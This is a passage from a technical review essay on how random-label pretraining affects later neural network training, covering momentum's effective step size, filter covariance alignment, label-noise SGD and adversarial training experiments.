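If the gradient stays near some value $g$, the sum approaches $g(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = g/(1-m)$. The weights then move as if the step size were $\eta/(1-m)$, the effective learning rate. With the team's settings of $m = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is 1.0, ten times the step size of vanilla SGD. The rows with and without momentum therefore differ in step size as well as momentum.

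There is good evidence that step size explains much of momentum's effect in ordinary training. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, found that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum when the step size is small. In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025), recurrent networks trained at the same effective learning rate but with different momentum values, including zero, had nearly the same training curves after the early phase.

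The equivalence has limits and may not hold at an effective rate of 1.0. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) derives the formula above and notes that it can fail for large momentum and large step sizes, because the gradient then changes before the running sum settles. According to *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023), plain SGD with a compensating step size matches momentum only up to a threshold, above which momentum does better. One reason is that momentum keeps training stable at higher effective rates. In *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023), momentum raises the largest effective rate that full-batch gradient descent can use by a factor of $(1+m)/(1-m)$, which is 19 at $m = 0.9$. Momentum might also have a separate benefit. Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization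 in deep learning*, describe a classification task in which gradient descent provably generalises better with momentum. All examples in the task share a feature, but some show it only with a small margin. Plain gradient descent memorises those examples, while gradient descent with momentum still learns the feature from them because it retains earlier gradients.

Liu and colleagues write that an "enormously large" step size for a few iterations could probably force vanilla SGD out of a bad initialisation. They say they kept to standard schedules to separate the effect of regularisation from that of the step size. But they changed the effective step size when they added momentum and left the step size at 0.1.

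Two of the reviewers questioned this point. One worried that a solution found with the small steps at the end of random-label training might easily be lost once true-label training began with large ones. The other, who did not support acceptance even after the reply, argued that a large step size alone might make the network forget the bad start. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022) lends some support to this idea. It proves that, for a class of functions, full-batch gradient descent with a large step size escapes local minima and reaches the global minimum, and it shows cases where small steps with added noise can't guarantee this. However, the result is about escaping bad local minima, while the concern here is that the network will reach a global minimum that generalises poorly.

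This reviewer also noticed that with all three measures, training accuracy plateaus below 100% for many epochs, until the step size drops. The network might lose the effects of its bad initialisation during this time, because its weights keep changing, whereas vanilla SGD has already fitted the data and almost stopped. That would also help explain why augmentation works, since changing the images every epoch makes them harder to fit.

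Liu and colleagues replied that they had tuned their settings only for fast convergence, as is usual. The reviewer answered that this can't be how they chose weight decay and momentum, because vanilla SGD converges faster in their own plots. On step size, Liu and colleagues wrote that smaller steps would only slow training and that larger ones would not reach state-of-the-art accuracy. This doesn't settle whether larger steps might undo the damage from the adversarial initialisation, and nobody had suggested that they would give the best accuracy.

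Three of the four reviewers favoured acceptance. The submitted title included the phrase "Explicit Regularization is Stronger than Implicit Bias". The meta-reviewers suggested changing "is" to "can be", and the published title drops the phrase. The evidence supports the weaker wording. Augmentation alone, which has no obvious connection with step size, closed all but 4 of the 29 points, so explicit regularisation can undo most of the harm. Vlaar and Frankle's results show that explicit regularisation can matter even when momentum is present. They trained a ResNet-18 with momentum and augmentation but no weight decay, and still found lower test accuracy after a random-label start, which agrees with the 0.7-point gap in the 2020 table.

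Liu and colleagues did not report a run of vanilla SGD from the adversarial start with a step size of 1.0, which would best explain the momentum row. If test accuracy recovered to about 89%, the larger steps would account for the improvement seen with momentum. If it stayed near 56%, or if training became unstable, momentum would be having an effect that plain SGD can't reproduce.

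## Random-label pretraining that speeds up later training

In *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018), Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues at the University of Fribourg tried using random labels to create a good initialisation, before anyone had used them to create a bad one. They wanted to make use of the huge supply of unlabelled video. They gave every clip in one collection a random label and trained a convolutional network for 200 epochs to memorise the labels, then trained the same network on a different collection with its correct labels.

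| Later training | Random-label pretraining | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 (6,766 clips) | UCF-101 | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| UCF-101 (13,320 clips) | HMDB51 | 32.9% | 34.6% |
| Kinetics (about 300,000 clips) | 40% of Sports-1M | 35.0% | 40.2% |

The gains on the two small collections could be noise, since only one figure is reported per setting. The five-point gain on Kinetics is more convincing, although pretraining on all of Sports-1M with its correct labels raised accuracy to 69.8%. The group also found that a network that had memorised one set of random labels memorised a reshuffled set much faster. They suggested that it had built a "memorization infrastructure", but did not say what this consisted of.

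### Larger weights

The gains might come simply from larger weights. Memorising random labels tends to make the weights grow, so a pretrained network begins its next task with larger weights than a fresh one. In a network with batch normalisation, such as the ResNet18 that Liu and colleagues used in 2020, larger weights make each training step smaller relative to the weights. Without normalisation, they make each step relatively larger, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers. If every layer of a five-layer network doubles in size, the gradient for each layer is $2^4 = 16$ times as large for the same error in the output. Each step is then eight times as large relative to the layer's weights, so the network may learn faster.

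Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, showed that weight growth can be enough to speed up learning. One of their tasks was sparse parity, where the input is a list of 20 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of six of them. The network has to learn which six, and it did this much faster when it trained first on a small sample with random labels and then on all of the roughly one million possible inputs with true labels.

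They explain this with a two-layer network. In a sample of $N$ examples, random labels agree with the network's output slightly more or less often than expected, by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This chance agreement pushes the output weights away from their small starting values. The gradient for the first layer, which has to find the six inputs, is proportional to the output weights, so it grows too. In their simplified model, output weights ten times as large make the second phase one tenth as long. Both the growth and the speed-up depended on the size of the first sample, and hardly at all on whether its labels were true or random. Choosing better starting weight sizes or step sizes for each layer gave much the same benefit without pretraining.

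### Removing the effect of weight size

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining still helps once this effect is removed. After pretraining on random labels, they multiplied each layer by a constant to restore its initial norm and replaced the final classification layer with a new one. They say that the rescaling leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but this is only approximately true because their layers have biases.

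They then trained the network on different images from the same dataset, either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with true labels or new random ones. No image appeared in both rounds, so the network could not benefit from labels it had already memorised. They compared each pretrained network with one trained from scratch with the same settings, using SGD with momentum and no weight decay or dropout. They also left out data augmentation, because it gives the network information that random labels alone do not supply, namely that different-looking copies of an image belong together.

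In their opening example, they pretrained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels from five classes, then trained it on 25,000 other images. It fitted the second set faster than a freshly initialised network did, whether the new labels were random or true. With true labels, its final test accuracy was lower than the fresh network's, as in the adversarial-initialisation experiments, but they did not investigate this.

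### Alignment

The explanation concerns the first layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ of its input $x$, plus a bias. In a convolutional network, $x$ is a small patch of the image, and a 3-by-3 patch with three colour values per pixel contains 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so patches vary a lot in some directions (such as all pixels getting brighter together) and little in others. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ describes this variation. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and the eigenvalue $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along direction $i$. The first layer's weight vectors $w$ also have a covariance matrix, $\Sigma_w$, with its own principal directions.

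Before training, the weights have no preferred direction. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels gives them the preferred directions of the data. Their proposition assumes that

- the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$;
- the labels are independent of the inputs;
- the starting weights of the first layer come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction.

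Then, after any number of training steps, a randomly chosen first-layer weight vector has mean zero, and its covariance $\Sigma_w$ is aligned with $\Sigma_x$. That is, every principal direction of the data is also a principal direction of the weights.

The proof relies on symmetry, which is easiest to see with a patch of just two neighbouring pixels. Suppose their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

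The principal directions are $(1,1)$, where both pixels get brighter together, and $(1,-1)$, where one gets brighter and the other darker. The variances along them are $2.5 + 1.5 = 4$ and $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$. The argument then has five steps:

1. Take any training run and construct a twin. In the twin, the two pixels of every image swap places, and so do the two starting weights of every first-layer unit. The labels and all the later layers stay the same.
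2. The twin is exactly as likely as the original. The two pixels have the same variance, so swapping them does not change the distribution of the images, and the same is true of the starting weights. Because the labels have nothing to do with the images, a swapped image is as likely to have any given label as the original image.
3. A first-layer unit uses its input only through the sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which is the same in both runs. The two networks therefore make the same predictions and have the same loss.
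4. The first-layer gradient in the twin is the original gradient with its two entries swapped. After one step the weights of the twin are still a swapped copy of the original weights, and this remains true after every later step.
5. So a unit is as likely to end up with the weights $(a, b)$ as with $(b, a)$.

It follows that both weights have the same variance, $p$, and the weight covariance must have the form

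$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ q & p \end{pmatrix}$$

Any such matrix has principal directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whatever the values of $p$ and $q$, and these are also the principal directions of the data. Reversing the signs of all pixels and weights instead of swapping them similarly shows that the mean is zero. With more pixels, the proof uses every rotation and reflection that leaves the data distribution unchanged. These always include a reflection along each principal direction.

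Step 2 relies on the labels being random, because with true labels a swapped image could be a less likely match for its label. The rest of the argument hardly depends on the details of training, so it holds for any number of classes, step size or design of the later layers, and with momentum or $\ell_2$ regularisation. Maennel and colleagues also include the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad, but this looks like a mistake. Both rescale the gradient separately for each coordinate, so rotating the data does not simply rotate their steps.

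The parity inputs vary equally in every direction, so they have no principal directions for the weights to match. The speed-up on parity must have another cause, so the two explanations are complementary.

Real images are not Gaussian and their patches overlap, so the proposition applies to them only roughly. To check it, Maennel and colleagues defined a misalignment score, which is zero when the weights are perfectly aligned with the data. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer's score stayed close to zero throughout training, and was much higher when they replaced the principal directions of the data with random ones. This held for both random and true labels. They think true labels behave similarly because a patch of nine pixels gives almost no information about whether the image shows a frog or a ship.

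The alignment is a property of the distribution of filters, so it is hard to see in any single filter. To estimate the principal directions of the weights, the team had to pool the filters of dozens of networks. When they compared two separate groups of 30 networks, the leading directions of the two groups agreed closely (an inner product of 0.974, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the twelfth directions agreed much less (0.645). The evidence is therefore strongest for the few directions in which the weights vary most.

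### From data variance to weight variance

The proposition gives the principal directions of the weights but not the variance along each one, so it does not determine $p$ and $q$ in the two-pixel example. Maennel and colleagues measured a curve $f$ that maps the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the data along a direction to the standard deviation $\tau_i$ of the weights along the same direction. On synthetic Gaussian data, the curve was smooth and typically rose and then fell, though in some settings it only rose or only fell. On CIFAR-10 it was less regular but had a similar shape.

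They suggested that the rise occurs because the weights move faster along directions in which the data vary more, and the fall because training compensates for directions with very large variance, which would otherwise dominate the unit's output. They had no formal argument for either explanation, and one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) complained that the reasoning, though testable, was hard to follow.

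Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found a formula for the curve in a simple case, a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and squared loss. Random labels in a finite dataset always correlate slightly with each direction of the data, and the size of this accidental correlation is proportional to $\sigma$. If $u_t$ is the size of the weights along a direction after $t$ steps with step size $\eta$, gradient descent amounts to

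$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(c\,\sigma - \sigma^2 u_t)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Starting from zero, this gives

$$u_t = \frac{c}{\sigma}\left(1 - (1 - \eta\sigma^2)^t\right)$$

In the first step the weights grow by $\eta c \sigma$, so directions with more variance get larger weights. In the long run the weights settle at $c/\sigma$, so these directions end up with smaller ones. In between, the high-variance directions have settled while the others are still growing, so weight size rises and then falls as variance increases. The table shows this for $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$. Its last two columns are the two directions of the two-pixel example, and I added a direction with less variance, as a larger patch would have.

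| Steps | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$, direction $(1,-1)$ | $\sigma = 2$, direction $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Very many | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After five steps the curve is rising, after ten it rises and then falls, and in the end it only falls. For the two pixels, the formula also gives $p$ and $q$, because the variances of the weights along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are $p + q$ and $p - q$. After one step these variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so $p = 0.025$ and $q = 0.015$, and the weight covariance is the data covariance divided by 100. After very many steps they are 0.25 and 1, so $p = 0.625$ and $q = -0.375$, and the weight covariance is the inverse of the data covariance. The units then respond mostly to the difference between the pixels, and the layer's output varies equally in both directions.

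The formula also describes real networks well. Its correlation with the first layers of VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.94, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that gave the best fit. Networks trained on true and on random labels had nearly the same curve, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 on three datasets. This similarity depends on the labels being unrelated to the individual directions. When they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images according to how much each varied along the fifteenth direction, the correlation with the random-label curve fell to about zero.

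They also froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights. For the deep networks, this made almost no difference to the loss curves or the accuracy. So an aligned first layer alone is unlikely to speed up a deep network much, and any large gain from pretraining has to involve later layers as well.

### Building the same start without random labels

If alignment explains the faster training, new filters with the same covariance should work as well as the pretrained ones. Maennel and colleagues tested this on a network with one convolutional layer of 64 filters and one fully connected layer. They pretrained it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, computed the covariance of its filters, and replaced the filters with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and that covariance. They initialised all the other weights randomly.

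On 10,000 new images, the network with the drawn filters and one that kept the pretrained filters both learned faster than one that started from scratch. The first two networks' learning curves, averaged over 12 runs, were nearly identical with both true and random labels. The gain in this small network thus comes from the covariance of the filters, not from any individual filter. Without the rescaling step, pretraining helped slightly more because the weights were larger.

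For deeper networks they went further and did no pretraining. They computed the principal directions of the image patches and used the 16 with the most variance as the first layer's filters. They then passed the images through that layer, used the top 16 principal directions of its output as the second layer's filters, and did the same for the third. The table compares these networks with three-layer networks pretrained on random labels. Both kinds then trained on 20,000 images with true labels.

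| Convolutional layers replaced | Test accuracy, 100 steps, constructed | Test accuracy, 100 steps, pretrained | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps, constructed | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| First | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| First two | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

After 100 steps, the constructed layers do as well as the pretrained ones. The choice of directions is essential, since using the 16 with the least variance instead gave a test accuracy of only 0.15. Changing how strongly each of the top 16 is weighted made little difference.

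Maennel and colleagues say that pretraining on random labels and using the constructed filters perform very similarly. After 1,000 steps, however, pretraining gives ten points more training accuracy, while the test accuracies are 0.57 with pretraining and 0.56 with the constructed filters. So alignment accounts for the early speed-up, and pretraining adds something else that helps the network fit its training images but hardly helps it classify new ones.

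Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, later initialised new networks with filters drawn from a distribution with the covariance of trained filters. This usually beat ordinary random initialisation, especially in short training runs, even when the trained network was much smaller than the new one. A covariance they specified by hand, without training any network, did as well or better and often added more than a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The trained networks had learned from true labels, so the benefit is not specific to random labels.

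In deeper layers, true and random labels lead to different weights. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compares the weight covariances of VGG-type networks and finds that networks trained on random labels encode images differently from networks trained on true labels. The particular choice of random labels made no difference, as one would expect if only the images shape the covariance.

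### How often pretraining helps

Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks with randomly chosen settings to see how common the effect is. They summarised each run by the area under its accuracy curve, which is larger for networks that learn faster. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on random labels often sped up later training, and transferring more layers generally increased the gain. They conclude that it "rarely hurts the training speed".

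The ImageNet results support this less well. Every pretrained ResNet18 learned faster, but the team had not rescaled the ResNets because it was unclear how to do so without changing their predictions. The gain may therefore come partly from the change in weight size that the study was designed to remove. In one of the two sets of ImageNet experiments, which used at most 50,000 images per round, none of the rescaled architectures gained from pretraining.

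The lack of data augmentation in the experiments also limits how far the results apply to ordinary practice. One reviewer pointed out that nearly all applications use augmentation, and still recommended testing it after reading the team's reply.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, tried to use the effect to adapt language models to images. They trained the GPT-2 architecture on images with random labels, then froze it and trained only a final linear layer on the true labels. On CIFAR-10, that layer reached 62.7% accuracy without the random-label phase. The phase added 11.5 points when the network started from random weights, and 19.6 when it started from weights trained on text.

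Their labels may not have been fully random. After the random-label phase, the networks scored 2.5% and 6.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest that the labels carried some information about the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes saw a similar drop with labels drawn only from the wrong classes. If the labels here were drawn the same way, they could account for part of the gain.

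### When later layers specialise

Random-label pretraining can also slow down later training, even after rescaling. Maennel and colleagues pretrained a second VGG16, like the first, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it learned the next 25,000 images more slowly than a fresh network.

To find out why, they counted how many of 5,000 held-out images activated each unit. An image gives a ReLU unit's weights no gradient if the unit outputs 0 for it, so a unit that outputs 0 for every image can recover only if changes in earlier layers revive it. Before pretraining, the two VGG16 networks had the same pattern of activity. During pretraining, units in the later layers specialised, responding to fewer images. In the network that later learned slowly, activity in those layers dropped sharply when the new task began and did not recover. The other network lost much less activity.

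Maennel and colleagues conclude that the slow network has fewer working units left for the new task, which hides the benefit of its aligned early layers. If so, a wider network should slow down less, because it has spare units. They tested this on a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 64, 128 or 1,024 units, and the slowdown decreased as that layer got wider. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since wider networks tend to train better anyway.

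The experiments do not isolate the cause of the specialisation. The VGG16 that pretraining helped was trained for 120 epochs on random labels from 5 classes. The one it hurt was trained for 80 epochs on 50 classes and had larger starting weights. Because these settings changed together, any of them could be responsible. One reviewer objected that the paper never specifies when pretraining helps or hurts. Another noted that alignment spreads up from the data while specialisation spreads down from the labels, and that the paper has no theory of how the two interact.

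Maennel and colleagues also compare the lost units to critical learning periods, in which a network that first trains on blurred images never fully adapts to sharp ones. One reviewer questioned this link and still did not fully understand it after the team replied. The published appendix says only that the two are similar.

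## When a random-label start does harm: later experiments and theory

In 2020, two groups trained networks first on random labels and then on true ones, and their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that the random-label start can sharply lower test accuracy, while Maennel and colleagues found that it usually speeds up later training. Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Setbacks*, note this contrast and ask when a random-label start leads to solutions that generalise poorly.

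### Two designs

| | Liu and colleagues | Maennel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images in later training | The same images as in pretraining | Different images from the same dataset |
| Pretraining | Several altered copies of each image, until the network fits every random label | Each image once, for 20 to 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 |
| Weights after pretraining | Unchanged | Rescaled to their initial norms (except in ResNet18), with a new output layer |
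| Later training | Vanilla SGD, or SGD with augmentation, $\ell_2$ regularisation and momentum | SGD with momentum and no regularisation |
| Main measurement | Final test accuracy | Training speed |

Most of the conflict comes from the last row, because a start can speed up training and still lead to a worse classifier. Maennel and colleagues pretrained two VGG16 networks. One then learned faster than a fresh network and the other more slowly, but both had lower final test accuracy on true labels than the fresh network. The group noted that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues had already seen a similar drop.

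Liu and colleagues saw no difference in speed between the two starts. This is only weak evidence against the speed-up, because a lead of a few epochs would be hard to see in their curves, which cover 300 or 350 epochs.

Momentum restored nearly all the lost accuracy in Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 runs but did not protect the VGG16 networks, which may be because the two groups used very different step sizes. With a step size of about 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, the VGG16 networks had an effective step size of about 0.1. This matches Liu and colleagues' vanilla SGD runs, which did worst, whereas their runs with momentum had an effective step size of 1.0. The VGG16 networks' lower test accuracy is what one would expect if momentum helps mainly by making the steps larger, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

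In the VGG16 experiment, the images with random labels did not overlap with the images used for later training, so a random-label start can do harm even when the network has not memorised wrong labels for those later images.

The damage may be mostly in the later layers. In several of Maennel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, VGG16 networks that kept only the first pretrained layer had higher test accuracy during training than networks trained from scratch. This did not happen in a second set of experiments with a wider range of settings. On ImageNet, they pretrained VGG16 on 500,000 images and then trained it on 500,000 others. In some cases its test accuracy was slightly higher than that of a network trained from scratch. They ran each setting only twice, so this is weak evidence of a benefit, but it suggests that a random-label start doesn't always do harm.

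*Target noise* (2026) also concerns training speed. It pretrains a network to reproduce random noise instead of random classes, without additional data, and the network then converges substantially faster than one that starts from ordinary random weights. The paper attributes this to structure that the noise training gives the weights, much as Maennel and colleagues do for random labels.

### What a linear model predicts

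SGD changes a linear model's weights only by adding multiples of the training examples, so one can work out exactly when pretraining on random labels does harm. If pretraining and later training use the same examples, every weight change is a combination of those examples, and only one combination fits the true labels. The model therefore ends at the same weights as it would without pretraining.

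Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + 2x_2$, so the right weights are $(1,2)$, and the only training example is $x = (1,2)$ with label 5. Pretraining from zero on the random label $-5$ gives the weights $(-1,-2)$. Training on the true label then moves them along the same line to $(1,2)$, where they would also have ended without pretraining.

The result changes if pretraining uses an altered copy. Setting the second entry of the example to zero, as Liu and colleagues did with pixels, gives $(1,0)$. If the random label of this copy is 3, pretraining gives the weights $(3,0)$. Later training can only add multiples of $(1,2)$, so it stops at

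$$(3,0) + 0.4\,(1,2) = (3.4,\; 0.8)$$

These weights also fit the training example, since $3.4 + 2 \times 0.8 = 5$. But they predict 0.8 for the new input $(0,1)$, and the right answer is 2. Pretraining on different images, as Maennel and colleagues did, can cause the same kind of harm because it can also move the weights in directions that later training never corrects.

Real networks can do worse after pretraining on random labels even when both rounds use the same images, without altered copies. The MIT group that tried this before Liu and colleagues saw test error rise by about ten points. The linear model can't explain this increase because its features are fixed. A network learns its own features in its hidden layers, so this pretraining can change the inputs to its later layers.

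Ravichandran and colleagues use minimal models of varying simplicity to study several hypotheses, including one about the quality of the network's internal representation and another that the harm depends on complex structure in the data. The linear example shows why a minimal model has to include at least one of these factors to reproduce the harm without altered copies.

### Escaping through fresh label noise

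Damian and colleagues used an even worse starting point. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, then on the true labels until its training loss was zero. Its test accuracy was 48%. They started a third round of training from these weights.

Ordinary SGD can't improve such a network. For squared loss, the gradient on example $i$ is

$$\bigl(f_i(w) - y_i\bigr)\,\nabla f_i(w)$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the network's prediction and $y_i$ the label. If every prediction equals its label, the gradient is zero for every example and so for every batch. The randomness of SGD normally comes from differences between batches, and here there are none.

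Damian and colleagues add noise to the labels at every step. In the squared-loss version, they replace $y_i$ with $y_i + \sigma$ or $y_i - \sigma$ at random, so the gradient is nonzero even when the network fits the original labels exactly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they instead flip each label with probability 0.2. The network cannot memorise this noise because it changes at every step.

A model with two weights shows how this noise changes the solution. Let the prediction be $w_1 w_2$ and the only label be 1. Any weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly, including $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1,1)$. The trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is one measure of sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution. At any perfect fit, the trace is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 4.25 at $(2, 0.5)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$, the flattest solution with positive weights.

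If $r$ is the prediction minus the noisy label, one step of SGD changes the weights to $w_1 - \eta r w_2$ and $w_2 - \eta r w_1$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$(w_1^2 - w_2^2)_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)_{\text{old}}$$

Without noise, $r$ is zero at $(2, 0.5)$ and the weights never move. If a coin toss at every step changes the label from 1 to either 0 or 2, and the step size is 0.1, the average of $r^2$ is at least 1, so the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ shrinks by at least 1% per step on average. Its expected value falls from 3.75 to at most 1.4 after 100 steps and at most 0.025 after 500. Meanwhile the prediction keeps fluctuating around 1, so the weights drift towards $(1,1)$.

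Damian and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They show that SGD with label noise behaves like training on a loss with an extra penalty:

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \lambda R(w), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and for small step sizes $R$ is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. The theorem applies when training starts close to a global minimum. It guarantees that training comes close to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is nearly zero, and it bounds the number of steps this takes. It does not guarantee that this point is the flattest solution or generalises well. Their argument for better generalisation relies on a bound that they describe as informal.

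The network that started at 48% came within 1% of the baseline, an ordinary SGD run from random weights. A second bad start, which came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%, reached the baseline. Neither experiment used data augmentation or weight decay. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell, but the figures come from only three runs per setting.

This correlation doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement, because a lower trace can partly reflect larger weights. In networks with batch normalisation, which ResNet18 usually has, larger weights shrink the second derivatives without changing the predictions.

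The theory is also relevant to the role of momentum in Liu and colleagues' results. With momentum $m$, the strength of the penalty becomes $\eta\sigma^2/(B(1-m))$. At $m = 0.9$ it is ten times as large as without momentum, the same factor by which momentum raises the effective step size, and Damian and colleagues think this is why their own runs did better with momentum. But their analysis assumes noise that persists after the network has fitted the data. Liu and colleagues added no such noise, so in their runs momentum could have had this kind of effect only earlier in training, while the network still made errors.

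### Longer pretraining and a more complicated function

Liu and colleagues made their random-label start worse by adding more copies of each image. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) varied the length of pretraining in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 20,000 MNIST digits, first with random labels and then with the true labels for 200 epochs. Longer random-label training led to higher final test error, averaged over 15 runs.

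Their main interest was in a measure of how complicated a network's function is, the Boolean mean dimension (BMD). To calculate it, they feed the network inputs in which every pixel is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as

$$f(s) = 0.8\,s_1 + 0.6\,s_1 s_2 s_3$$

The variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared weights, $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. The BMD is the average number of inputs per product, with each product counted in proportion to its share of the variance. Here it is $0.64 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 3 = 1.72$. A linear function has a BMD of 1. A parity of six inputs has a BMD of 6, because changing any one of the six always changes the output.

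A network with 784 inputs has far too many products to list, but there is a simpler way to calculate the BMD. For each input, take half the change in $f$ when that input flips, square it and average over random settings of the other inputs. The BMD is the sum of these averages divided by the variance of $f$. In the example, the averages for the three inputs are 1, 0.36 and 0.36, which again add up to 1.72. For a ten-class classifier, Demyanenko and colleagues calculate the BMD of each class's log-probability and average the ten values.

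The "twin peaks" in the title are the peaks in test error and BMD that appear as a network grows, both at about the size where it can just fit its training data. In the random-label experiment, BMD and test error also rose together as pretraining got longer. Networks pretrained for longer on random labels therefore depended more on combinations of many pixels, even after 200 epochs of training on true labels. This agrees with the contorted decision boundary in Liu and colleagues' toy example.

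The BMD can be computed without data, and multiplying the network's output by a constant doesn't change it. But larger weights in the first layer can still raise it, because they make the hidden units respond less linearly. Demyanenko and colleagues do not report rescaling the weights after pretraining, so growing weights might explain part of the rise. A low BMD also doesn't guarantee good generalisation. In a simpler model that they analysed mathematically, very strong regularisation gave a low BMD and poor test results.

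Their setup also differs from Liu and colleagues'. Unless they specify otherwise, they train with Adam, which has momentum built in, at a small step size of 0.0001. If they used it here too, momentum alone is not enough to prevent the harm. Their hidden units were tanh, which, unlike ReLUs, do not output exactly 0 over a whole range of inputs. Dead ReLUs, which Maennel and colleagues blame for the slow learning of one VGG16 network, therefore can't be the only way that random labels damage a network.

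### Adversarial training from an adversarial initialisation

If the harm comes from decision boundaries that run too close to the training images, adversarial training might remove it by pushing the boundaries away. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to make the network fail, whereas an adversarial initialisation is only a set of starting weights. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*.

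In its basic form, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \text{ close to } x_i} \; \ell\bigl(f_w(x_i'),\, y_i\bigr)$$

In Dong and colleagues' main experiments, "close" means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They attack an image by changing it in ten small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after this attack.

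They tested two versions of the method on CIFAR-10. PGD-AT follows the formula above and trains only on the altered images. TRADES trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the network's prediction differs on the altered version. The two performed similarly on true labels, but PGD-AT failed to train at all on random labels, even with larger networks and different optimisers. TRADES reached 99.8% training accuracy on the original images and 99.6% on the altered ones, but its accuracy on ordinary test images was at chance level.

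Dong and colleagues trace the failure of PGD-AT to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can change which alteration of an image is worst, and this may abruptly change the gradient. With random labels, the network has no shared patterns to learn while the gradients fluctuate. PGD-AT did fit the random labels when they began with the loss on the original images and gradually shifted it to the altered ones, so the network had enough capacity and the problem was in the training.

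Dong and colleagues also report that explicit regularisation does not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise altered images with random labels, but their figures only partly support this. With data augmentation and weight decay together, TRADES still fitted 99.3% of the original images, but training accuracy on the altered images fell from 99.6% to 69.6%. On true labels, the same two regularisers lowered accuracy on the altered images by only about two points. The regularisers may only have slowed memorisation, as Arpit and colleagues found in ordinary training, but the effect was large within the training time that Dong and colleagues used.

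A later study repeated Liu and colleagues' test with TRADES, because PGD-AT could not fit random labels. With vanilla SGD, the random-label start led to worse test accuracy. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the two starts ended at nearly the same accuracy.

The harm therefore persists under TRADES, which penalises predictions that change close to the training images. Later training with TRADES should correct decision boundaries that lie very close to those images, so such boundaries are less likely to be the whole explanation.

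Dong and colleagues also tested whether four measures of complexity could predict which adversarially trained networks would generalise. Two were based on the size of the weights and one on how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. By these three measures, networks trained on random labels sometimes looked simpler than networks trained on true labels. The fourth, the flatness of the loss as the weights change, was the most reliable. Label noise favours the same kind of property in Damian and colleagues' experiments.

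## Giving the same images new random labels again and again

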